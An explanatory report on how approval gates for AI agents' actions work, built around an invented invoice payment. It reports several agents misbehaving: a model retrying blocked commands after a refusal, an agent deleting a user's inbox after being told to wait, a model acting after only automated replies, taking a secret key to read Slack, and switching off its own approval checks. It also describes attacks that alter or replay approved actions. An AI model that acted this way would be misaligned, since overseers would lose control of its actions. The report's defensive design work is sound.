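# Approval interfaces for AI agent actions: inboxes, one-time links, notifications and phones

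## What happens between an agent's proposal and its action

An approval interface is the screen, message or button a person uses to approve or reject an action that an AI agent has proposed. The agent might propose to pay a supplier, email a customer or delete a folder, and the software around the agent holds the action until the person answers.

An agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) connected to other software. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines a tool-calling agent as a language model with a list of tools that it can invoke by generating a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, for example a payment function with a supplier, an amount and an account number. The model writes only this text. Ordinary code reads it, contacts the bank or the mail server,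 and returns the result to the model as more text. Approval takes place after the model writes the call and before the code carries it out, when the action is fully specified but has not yet happened.

Most calls pass that point without stopping, since nobody needs to approve an invoice lookup. OpenAI sorted the actions of Operator, its January 2025 web-browsing agent, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Its *Operator System Card* therefore lists purchases, emails and deleting calendar events among the actions that call for safeguards such as explicit confirmation. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who run agents on its servers, has a similar list (payments, deletions, messages to outsiders, changes to access rights) and adds that regulation may require a human decision regardless of how risky the developer thinks the action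 is. The hardest cases are irreversible actions, whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or effort. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, for example, but rarely after the recipient has emptied the account.

### From proposal to result

From here on, this report uses an invented example of a company whose accounts-payable agent matches supplier invoices against orders and pays them. The agent proposes to pay invoice 4471, for 18,400 euros, to a supplier whose bank account changed two days ago. A finance lead on a train, with only a phone, must decide whether to approve the payment. The supplier may have moved to another bank, or a fraudster may have written to the company in the supplier's name and given a new account number. The tool call looks the same in both cases.

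The agent first writes the payment call, with the invoice number, the amount and the account. The system intercepts the call and stores an approval request, which is a record of one action an agent proposes, waiting for a person's decision. The record has to contain the tool and every argument, because the person will judge the call from this record and the software will later run it from the same record. The agent then stops work on the payment. In Code Mode, a Cloudflare product in which a model writes small programs that call tools, the interrupted program gets no provisional result, as Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains. The program therefore cannot go on to tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

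Next, the system notifies the approver, the person entitled to decide the request. The notice can go by email, chat or phone, and it only points to the stored record. If the notice doesn't arrive, the decision is delayed, but the request remains on record.

The finance lead then approves or rejects the proposal. Some systems offer more options. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) describes an email assistant whose user can also edit the draft or send it back with comments. An edit changes what the person is authorising. If the finance lead cuts the amount to 8,400 euros, the agent's original call no longer matches the decision, so the system needs a way to tie an approval to one exact action. This is called binding, and the next section covers it.

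Money moves only when the execution gate acts on the decision. The gate is code outside the agent that runs an action only if a valid approval exists. It looks up the stored decision, checks that it covers this payment and is still valid, and either calls the bank or cancels the payment.

Finally, the agent learns the result, and a refusal should come with a reason. A message such as "Rejected: confirm the new account with the supplier by telephone" gives the model a next step, whereas a bare error encourages it to try again. Models sometimes try to get round even a clear refusal. OpenAI tested how its models behave after Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands in its coding tool Codex, has blocked an action and told the agent not to attempt anything similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 percent of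 runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. A gate therefore has to check the second attempt at invoice 4471 as strictly as the first.

### Why the gate sits outside the agent

A much simpler design is to write "ask before you pay anything" in the agent's instructions and build no gate. Whether the agent asks then depends on the model still having that text in its input and acting on it.

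In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her main email inbox to OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step in which agent software condenses earlier material to fit the model's limited input, and the instruction was lost. Nothing between the agent and the mail server checked whether she had agreed to the deletions. She typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" while they continued, and finally ran to the computer. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

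OpenAI has published test results on how reliably its models ask for approval. It trains them to follow a written confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval. In tests of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1.00 for confirming financial transactions and 0.93 for confirmations in general. Harder tests that came with Astra put the models in workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar records, though every task had a safe route to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 percent of cases without the written policy and 7.4 percent with it. For Astra the figures were 6.8 and 4.3 percent. These tests are adversarial, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. Still, the policy is clearly worth having, and the remaining error rates are clearly too high for a company that pays invoices all day.

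An agent may also ask for permission and then act without receiving it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which the model was tempted to attack outside targets. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81 percent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent). In some of those cases, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. The model often suspected that the exercise was simulated, so the figure may not carry over to real work. An execution gate would prevent such actions because it requires a stored decision by an approver, which an automated message is not.

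The most direct evidence that a check outside the model helps comes from an experiment without human approvers. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used a simulated airline help desk whose tools carry out any well-formed request. The rules about refunds and changes exist only in a document the model is told to follow. In 78 percent of the failures with gpt-4o-mini, a small model, the booking data ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The researchers then added four short pieces of code that compared each proposed change with the database and either let it through or returned a reason for refusing it. With gpt-4o-mini, success over 50 tasks rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a second set of runs gave nearly the same gain. The stronger gpt-5.2 went from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, which the researchers call suggestive because they did not repeat the test.

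Nearly all of their gain came from a single check that was right every time it fired. Another was right only 5 percent of the time, so running a check outside the model does not make it reliable. Their gates also fail open, so the action runs if the checking code crashes. That is sensible in a benchmark, where a crash should not count as a refusal, but the 18,400 euro payment must not go ahead if the decision is missing or unreadable.

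An approval gate is also useless if an accounts-payable agent can reach the bank without going through it, or can edit its own approval settings. In Code Mode, the programs that the model writes never receive the passwords or keys of the services they use, direct network connections are off by default, and every call to a connected service passes through Cloudflare's runtime, the software that applies the approval rules. OpenAI's simulations of Astra at work inside the company show why such measures are useful. Asked to investigate duplicate notifications, the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Asked to set up an hourly helper for code changes, it switched off per-action approval for that helper. Serious flags of this kind were rare, at 34 in 54,218 tasks.

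### How software holds the pause

The finance lead may answer in two minutes or after a long weekend. Keeping a program running while it waits is wasteful, and a restart would lose the request. Agents therefore usually save their state to storage, stop, and resume when the decision arrives. LangGraph, the agent framework Chase describes, saves the agent's state between actions for this purpose. Restate, another such product, creates a callback identifier for the approver's answer to refer to, and the agent shuts down until the answer arrives.

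Cloudflare documents three versions of the pause:

| Pattern | Who builds in the pause | What waits | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question from a tool server | Developer of the tool server | One request to that server | Minutes |
| Durable workflow | Developer of the agent application | A task or a single tool operation | Months or years |
| Approval of a connector call | Developer of the coding agent | One call in a program the model wrote | Until an expiry the developer sets |

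A tool server can ask the user a question through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's application displays the question, which can be a form for information that is not sensitive, or a web address where the user completes a login or payment away from the agent. A payment server might use the form to ask the finance lead for a cost centre. The server's developer decides when to ask, so the company that runs the agent cannot count on these questions as a safeguard. Until recently, such pauses could also tie up a connection. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes how the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 lets an agent wait for approval without a long-lived connection.

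In a durable workflow, the developer, not the model, sets the order of steps in advance, such as validating an expense, waiting for approval and processing the payment. Cloudflare's examples wait up to seven days, send a reminder after four hours and escalate to a manager after twenty-four. One example handles an expired wait by testing for an empty answer and stopping with an error. The full expense workflow at the start of the same guide has no such test before processing, so if an expired wait does return an empty answer, the expense would go through without anyone's approval.

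A connector links the model's program to an outside service, and the runtime handles approval of a connector call by running the program twice. Suppose the model writes a program that looks up invoice 4471, fetches the supplier's record and pays. The lookups run and the runtime logs their results. At the payment, which the developer has marked as needing approval, the runtime stores the pending call and aborts the program. Once the finance lead approves, the runtime restarts the program from the top. It returns the logged results of the lookups instead of running them again, makes the payment and continues the program. If a call in the second run has different arguments from the first, for example because the program computed the payment date from the clock, the runtime ends the run with an error.

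Replay protects against repeating actions, but it also reuses the results of earlier lookups. If someone corrects the supplier's bank details while the request waits, the second run uses the old record by default. A developer can mark that lookup to run again on each pass. If the new record then changes the account number in the payment call, the call no longer matches the logged one, and the runtime ends the run with an error before any money moves. Cloudflare labels Code Mode experimental, so these details may change.

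### What approval is not

Approval differs from supervision, in which a person watches the agent work and can step in. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra is supervision, because it alerts staff, who can stop the work. If nobody responds, a supervised agent carries on, whereas an action that needs approval does not happen. Yue was supervising at the end, but from a room where she could not stop the agent. The finance lead will be out of signal for part of the journey, so they cannot supervise the agent but can still approve its actions.

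Reviewing an action afterwards cannot prevent the payment, though it may catch the next one. Code Mode logs calls and can roll back a program's actions in reverse order, but only those that a developer has written a way to reverse. Rejecting a request does not trigger a rollback, so if the agent had already marked invoice 4471 as settled in the ledger, that entry would remain after the finance lead rejected the request.

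In an automatic check, code or a second model replaces the human approver and decides before the action whether to allow it. The airline gates and Auto-review are both automatic checks. A rule can detect that a bank account changed two days ago and hold every such payment without taking up anyone's time, but it cannot ring the supplier to confirm the change. It is sensible to let rules settle the cases they can and send the rest to a person. This also limits approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people face many requests, most of them harmless.

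Agents also send people messages that are not approval requests. Chase separates notifying someone of an event and asking a question from submitting an action for review, though an inbox may well show all three side by side. If the agent asks whether the company still buys from a supplier and the finance lead taps "yes", the gate should still block any payment, because the tap answered a question about the supplier and did not approve a payment.

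## What one approval authorises

An approval is permission for one exact action, given by one person and valid until a stated time. When the finance lead approves the payment of invoice 4471, the company may send 18,400 euros once, to one bank account, before a certain hour. The approval does not cover a second payment, a different account or anything else the agent proposes.

Many systems record much less, for example only that somebody logged in and pressed "approve" at some point during the agent's run. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves a machinery order after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a new shipping address. The scan still proves who she is, but she never agreed to the new order. Tsipursky argues that any material change should void the approval,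 and that permission for one narrow action might last five minutes.

Companies often want two signatures on a large payment. Under this definition, that means two approvals of the same action, and the execution gate releases the payment only when it has both.

### Binding the approval to the payment

Systems usually bind an approval to its action with an action fingerprint, which is a cryptographic hash of the action. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal characters.

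The hash depends on the exact characters, so the software must always write the same payment in the same way. A program that put the amount before the account on Monday and after it on Tuesday would get two fingerprints for one payment. An internet standard, RFC 8785, prevents this by sorting the field names, removing optional spaces and fixing the format of numbers. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, use it in Agent Step-Up (ASU), an experimental gateway that holds an agent's tool calls for approval. Written this way, the payment looks like this:

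```json
{"account":"DE89370400440532013000","amount_cents":1840000,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"4471","supplier":"S-208","tool":"pay_invoice"}
```

The amount is a whole number of cents because programming languages differ in how they write decimals. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which also binds approvals to a hash, writes decimals in Python's format. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample values would hash differently in a checker written in another language. Such a mismatch blocks a valid payment but doesn't let an unapproved one through.

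The software hashes this line when the agent proposes the payment and stores the fingerprint with the approval request. The finance lead's decision applies to that fingerprint. Just before paying, the gate uses the same fixed order to write out the call it is about to send, then hashes it. If the new fingerprint matches the stored one, the gate makes the payment.

Now suppose the finance lead approves at 10:05, and at 10:07 someone changes the supplier's bank details again. The agent picks up the new record and submits the payment with this account:

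```json
{"account":"NL91ABNA0417164300","amount_cents":1840000,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"4471","supplier":"S-208","tool":"pay_invoice"}
```

The invoice, supplier and amount are the same, but the fingerprint is different, so the gate refuses and the finance lead has to decide again. The gate can refuse without establishing which account is genuine, because nobody approved this one. As a further precaution, ASU runs the stored call rather than whatever the agent sends after the approval, and returns an error if the two differ.

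The fingerprint protects only the details that go into it. If the line above contained the supplier number but not the account, and the payment code looked up the account at the last moment, a fraudster could redirect the money without changing the fingerprint. The fields must therefore hold the final values. For files, ASU writes out the full path and follows symbolic links (file names that point to another file) before it hashes. An approval to run a script should likewise cover the script's contents, because an agent that can edit the file can change what the same command does. The agent's explanation of the payment stays out of the fingerprint because rewording it doesn't change where the money goes.

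Sometimes the call stays the same while the facts around it change. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a company approves an invoice and then blocks the vendor. The paper's proposed system ties each approval to the current state of the task as well as to the action, so the block voids the approval. For invoice 4471, the gate could check that the supplier is not blocked and the invoice is still unpaid. Tying the approval to the supplier's whole record would be too strict, because a new telephone number would stop the payment.

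Developers cannot assume that their agent framework does any of this. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether someone could change an action between approval and execution, and got measurable results for eight approval mechanisms in widely used agent software. Three resisted the change and one resisted it in part. The other four, including LangGraph's, could run something other than what the approver had seen. LangGraph executes whatever arguments are in its saved state when the agent resumes, so anyone who can change that state can change the payment. The tests cover each product's documented default, and a careful team can add the missing protection itself.

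The same researchers also ran scripted attacks against an approval that covered an agent's whole run instead of one call. Changing the arguments after approval and reusing a spent approval both worked every time, but neither worked against ASU. They say this result is expected because it follows from the design. It doesn't show how often such attacks happen in practice.

### Request states and single execution

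An approval request moves through a small number of states:

| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The request waits for a decision | Approved, rejected, expired or superseded |
| Approved | The approver agreed, and the result is not yet known | Executed or failed; before the action starts, also expired, superseded or rejected (if the approver withdraws) |
| Rejected | The approver refused or withdrew | Nothing |
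| Expired | A deadline passed before the decision or before the action started | Nothing |
| Superseded | A changed version replaced this request | Nothing |
| Executed | The action ran and took effect | Nothing |
| Failed | The action started but did not take effect | Nothing; another attempt needs a new request |

Expiry involves two deadlines. The first limits how long a request waits for an answer, and can be several days. The second limits how long an approval stays valid after it is given. A short limit here leaves less time for the facts to change, and fifteen minutes is plenty for a payment that should go out at once. If the company sends its payments overnight, the second deadline has to fall after that run.

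Two people may also answer the same request. Suppose the finance lead taps "reject" at the moment a deputy taps "approve". A program that first reads the state and then writes the decision can go wrong here, because both copies of it may read "pending" before either writes. Both then save their answers, and the later one overwrites the earlier. The remedy is to check and change the state in a single database command:

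```sql
UPDATE approval_requests
SET    state = 'approved',
       decided_by = 'deputy',
       run_before = now() + interval '15 minutes'
WHERE  id = 'req-812'
  AND  state = 'pending'
  AND  decide_before > now()
  AND  fingerprint = :fingerprint_shown;
```

A rejection uses the same conditions. If two people decide on the same request, the database applies their commands one after the other and reports how many rows each one changed. The first changes one row, and the second changes none because the request is no longer pending. The second person should then see their colleague's decision instead of a confirmation. The last condition requires the fingerprint of the version on the approver's screen to match the stored one, so nobody can approve a new version from an old page.

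The gate needs a similar command before it contacts the bank:

```sql
UPDATE approval_requests
SET    started_at = now()
WHERE  id = 'req-812'
  AND  state = 'approved'
  AND  started_at IS NULL
  AND  run_before > now()
  AND  fingerprint = :fingerprint_of_call;
```

Before sending a payment, the gate tries to set the start time on the approved request. It sends the payment if this update changes one row and stops if it changes none. Two copies of the gate may pick up the same request, but only one can set the start time.

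The order matters because the connection can break after the bank receives the payment but before its reply arrives. The gate then cannot tell whether the money has gone, and if it tries again, the supplier may receive 36,800 euros. If the gate recorded the payment only after the bank's reply, a crash between the two would leave the approval looking unused, and the gate would pay again after restarting. *Beyond Approved Actions* therefore has the software claim the approval before the irreversible step, so that a retry or a second worker finds it already used.

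A gate that claims the request first can crash after setting the start time but before contacting the bank. Nobody then gets paid, and the request stays in the approved state. This is better than paying twice, since the company can pay late more easily than it can recover a second payment. To find out whether the payment arrived, the gate can ask the bank. It can also attach the request's identifier to every attempt as an idempotency key, which lets the bank recognise a repeated instruction and return the first result instead of paying again. If the bank offers neither option, a person has to check the account before anyone starts another attempt.

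The fingerprint cannot prevent double payment, because two identical payments have the same fingerprint. Single use depends on the request's record, which should be kept outside the agent's saved state. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring the agent to an earlier saved state and resuming it made an approved action run a second time. The approval had no identifier or expiry of its own, so restoring the old state made it usable again.

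The company could also pay invoice 4471 twice if an agent that never learned the result of the first call writes a new one and the finance lead approves it. ASU merges identical retries into one request. The company should also have a rule in its ledger that it pays each invoice only once, because two valid approvals would otherwise allow two payments.

### A precedent in payment law

European banks already work under a rule of this kind. PSD2, the EU's second payment services directive, requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, which means payers must prove their identity with at least two of something they know, something they have and something they are. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), this proof produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once.

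Article 5 adds what the regulation calls dynamic linking. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. A thief who obtains a code for an 18,400-euro payment to one supplier therefore cannot use it to pay another account.

The rule applies to payment service providers, not to a company's internal approvals. The company's own bank may also be exempt, because Article 17 exempts dedicated corporate payment processes that the authorities consider equally secure. For most agent actions, an approval also has to cover more than an amount and a payee. For example, an approval to email a customer has to cover the text and attachments as well as the address.

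Still, the principle carries over to agents, as Gervais argues in *What proof of human presence must mean*. He proposes a test that any development team could run. The team starts with a valid approval, then changes the destination, widens the permissions, swaps the file or lets the approval expire. The system should refuse each time unless the original approval explicitly allowed the change. The team then checks whether the same approval works for a second transfer or at a different service.

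### Price changes, edits, batches and "always allow"

**The price moves by 2 percent after approval.** Suppose invoice 4471 were in dollars and a change in the exchange rate raised the payment to 18,768 euros. The fingerprint would no longer match, so strictly, the finance lead should be asked again, which is tiresome if the rate moves every few minutes. The finance lead could instead approve a payment of up to 18,800 euros, with the limit shown on the screen and included as a field in the fingerprint. The approved action is still exact, because the gate can check without judgement whether a payment is within the limit.

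The gate should not have a hidden tolerance. If a developer lets through anything within 5 percent, the company can pay 19,320 euros when the finance lead agreed to 18,400. A limit also suits an exchange rate better than a price the supplier sets, because the supplier may charge the full amount. The payment rules have a rough parallel for card payments. When the payer agrees to block a sum in advance, as hotels often request, the code is specific to the blocked amount.

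**The approver edits the action.** If the finance lead cuts the amount to 8,400 euros and taps "approve", the fingerprint changes, so the software marks the old request as superseded and opens a new one. The same tap can approve the new request if the screen showed the edited payment in full beforehand, since the finance lead both wrote and approved the new version. The agent must receive the new amount, or it may record the whole invoice as settled.

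If the finance lead instead replies with a written comment, such as "pay less than half for now", the model has to turn that into an amount, and the resulting payment needs its own approval. Edits can also undermine controls on staff, because a person who may change the account number and approve the result can send money anywhere without anyone else checking. Changing the account should therefore send the request to someone else, even if reducing the amount does not.

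**One approval covers 200 records.** Suppose an agent requests approval to delete 200 inactive suppliers. The fingerprint has to cover the list itself, because a search rule such as "all suppliers without an order since 2022" may match 203 suppliers when the deletion runs. The European Banking Authority, an EU supervisory body, took the same view of batch payments after Malta's central bank pointed out that a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. According to its *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, the authentication code must be linked to every payee, and adding, deleting or modifying any account number invalidates the code.

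Article 5 is looser about amounts. It requires the code for a batch to be specific to the total and the payees, so as worded, the code could remain valid if 10,000 euros moved from one payee to another. An agent's gate can easily be stricter by hashing every record with its amount, or with its values before and after the change. It also has to track each record separately, so that if 140 deletions succeed and 60 fail, a retry is limited to the 60. These measures don't help the finance lead judge 200 records on a phone, and someone can approve an exactly specified batch without reading it.

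An "Always allow" button creates a standing permission that also covers future actions of the same kind. This permission does not fit the definition of an approval, because nobody has seen those actions yet. It is better to treat it as a rule a person has made and to store it separately, with its own limits.

Payment law provides two ways for one approval to cover later payments. A payer can add a payee to a list of trusted beneficiaries, or set up a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. Either step requires strong authentication, which the bank may then skip for the later payments. Payments to a trusted beneficiary can vary in amount, whereas only the date can vary within a series.

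ASU's standing permissions fall between these two. The gateway, not the agent, writes the permission from the action the person has just approved. Every argument stays fixed unless the permission explicitly lets it vary within limits, such as a maximum amount. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can never vary. Each permission applies to one tool in one session and has an expiry, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. By default, once a user's actions pass five in ten minutes, or 200 dollars in value, the gateway requires a fresh approval even if a permission covers the action.

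A standing permission can make people more or less safe, depending on how carefully they grant it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tried to use a permission for a new recipient. A simulated approver who read the main fields but sometimes missed a difference let the attack through 20 percent of the time without standing permissions and never with them. For an approver who often approved without reading, standing permissions raised the rate from 30 to 70 percent, because one careless tap also approved the later uses. The researchers chose the error rates, so the numbers illustrate the trade-off and do not measure how people behave.

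If the new account for invoice 4471 belongs to a fraudster, "always allow payments to this account" would let the agent pay every later invoice there without asking. The software should not offer this button when an account is new. The payment record should also show whether someone approved the particular payment or it went out under a standing permission, and who granted that permission. Gervais warns that describing both as "human-approved" hides the difference.

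### When the screen is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the approver sees the action the software has fingerprinted. On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than 1.5 billion dollars because its signers did not see the action they were approving. The exchange was making a scheduled transfer, which at least three people had to sign, from the cold wallet where it kept reserves to the hot wallet it used for daily business (Bybit, 2025).

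Bybit's signers saw what looked like the intended transfer. The screen "showed the correct address", chief executive Ben Zhou said in a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Confirms $1.4 Billion Ethereum Hack, Blames 'Masked' Transaction*. But they actually signed a message that changed the program controlling the cold wallet, Zhou wrote in a post quoted by CoinGeek. The change gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they emptied it.

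The signers also had hardware wallets, small devices that hold the signing keys. According to an account in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM), they approved the request without checking its full details on these devices. Checking might not have been enough. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the genuine and false requests would have looked in common wallet software. A careful review could have caught the slight difference between them, but the underlying data was not in a form that people can read.

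At Bybit, the signatures were valid for exactly the message that the network executed, so binding did not fail and a comparison of fingerprints would have passed. Requiring several signers did not help, because all of them believed the same false display.

The same could happen with the supplier payment if the finance lead's phone showed the supplier's old account while the stored request contained the new one. The finance lead would approve, the fingerprint would match and the money would go to the new account. Showing the fingerprint on the screen would not help, because nobody can recognise an account number in 64 hexadecimal characters. Code that the agent cannot change therefore has to fill the approval screen from the stored record. Article 5 similarly requires banks to protect the integrity of both the payment and what they display to the payer.

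A signature from the approver's phone does not remove this dependence. Kodathala and colleagues point out that with a passkey, a signing key held on the phone, the device signs the data it receives without displaying it. The signature shows which fingerprint the phone signed, but only a trustworthy approval page can ensure that the finance lead saw the matching payment.

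## How well people decide when asked to approve

A finance lead may tap "approve" without reading the screen, even when it shows the right account. A company needs two numbers to measure how well people decide. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that approvers approve. The legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable requests that they approve.

An approver who checks nothing can still have a perfect unsafe approval rate or a perfect legitimate approval rate. A finance lead who rejects every request has an unsafe approval rate of zero, but no supplier gets paid. If the finance lead approves every request instead, the legitimate approval rate is 100 percent, but all the fraudulent requests are approved too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an experiment with four approval screens (covered in the next section), therefore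 measured decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests.

An overall approval rate is even less informative. Suppose the finance lead decides on 1,000 payment requests in a quarter, ten of them fraudulent, and approves 970. They may have rejected all ten frauds and 20 good payments, or they may have rejected 30 good payments and approved every fraud. The overall rate is 97 percent either way, and the legitimate approval rate is 98 percent in the first case and 97 percent in the second, but the unsafe approval rate rises from zero to 100 percent.

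Approval fatigue is a decline in attention over many requests, so showing it requires comparing early decisions with later ones. If people approve a harmful request at the start, the cause is something else, such as not understanding the request or not believing that anything bad could happen.

### Anthropic's test with planted commands

The largest published test of how well people decide comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The agent used to ask its user for approval before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

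Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, whereas most single commands need none. Careful users would also approve about 97 percent of prompts if nearly all the commands were harmless.

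The company therefore also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, which makes their unsafe approval rate 86.4 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

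| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed, rejecting 5 percent of them, compared with 15 percent of the commands it blocked.

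Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Claude Code users in general reject 3 percent of all prompts, so by that stage the testers were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from ordinary ones.

This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking less often might have kept the approval rate near that early figure, which was already too high.

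Many users have also reduced the number of prompts by granting standing permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. About 62 percent had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

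*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what would happen. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how common such cases are.

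### Does it follow that most prompts should go?

The argument for auto mode is that people approve prompts by habit and a classifier catches more of the dangerous commands than they do, so the classifier should replace most prompts.

The evidence for habit is strong, although the 13.6 percent may not apply elsewhere. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and may have assumed that nothing could break. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 82 percent of developers said they were more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. A finance lead with real money at stake could do much better than the testers and still approve a good share of frauds.

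Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This supports the laboratory result but is not conclusive, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task.

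The claim that a classifier catches more rests mainly on a company's tests of its own product on obviously dangerous commands. Classifiers do worse on harder cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not approved overwriting the project's history.

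That version blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a considerably higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because the classifier did not check some file edits. Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constant confirmation, but he points to the 11 percent of commands that still got through and wants more independent tests. He would rather not give the agent access to harmful tools and data at all. None of these harder tests had people judge the same cases, so how far the classifier outperforms people on them is unknown.

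Even if both premises hold, the conclusion applies only to actions like those tested. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. Auto mode also returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

A command to delete a database looks dangerous to anyone who can read it, but the finance lead can't tell from the payment of invoice 4471 alone whether it is fraudulent. The approval prompt helps only if they phone the supplier before approving.

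### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to cut prompts is to let people set rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study whose hypotheses and analysis plan were public before the data came in. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and personal accounts. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

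One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model had screened the actions beforehand. It let eight necessary ones run and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

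| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| Model screened first | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 14 points less than the group with the screening model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

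The rules failed mostly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without blocking any necessary actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

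This group's high approval rate when asked is harder to explain. Some of the gap may come from selection, because participants who distrusted a category could choose "never" and then saw no requests from it. Selection cannot explain much of the gap for spending, where 31 of 35 participants chose "ask". Those 31 approved unrequested travel insurance 61 percent of the time, against 35 percent in the group asked to approve every action. Participants also contradicted what they had said before the task about how the assistant should handle certain actions. They approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests that matched an earlier answer of "never".

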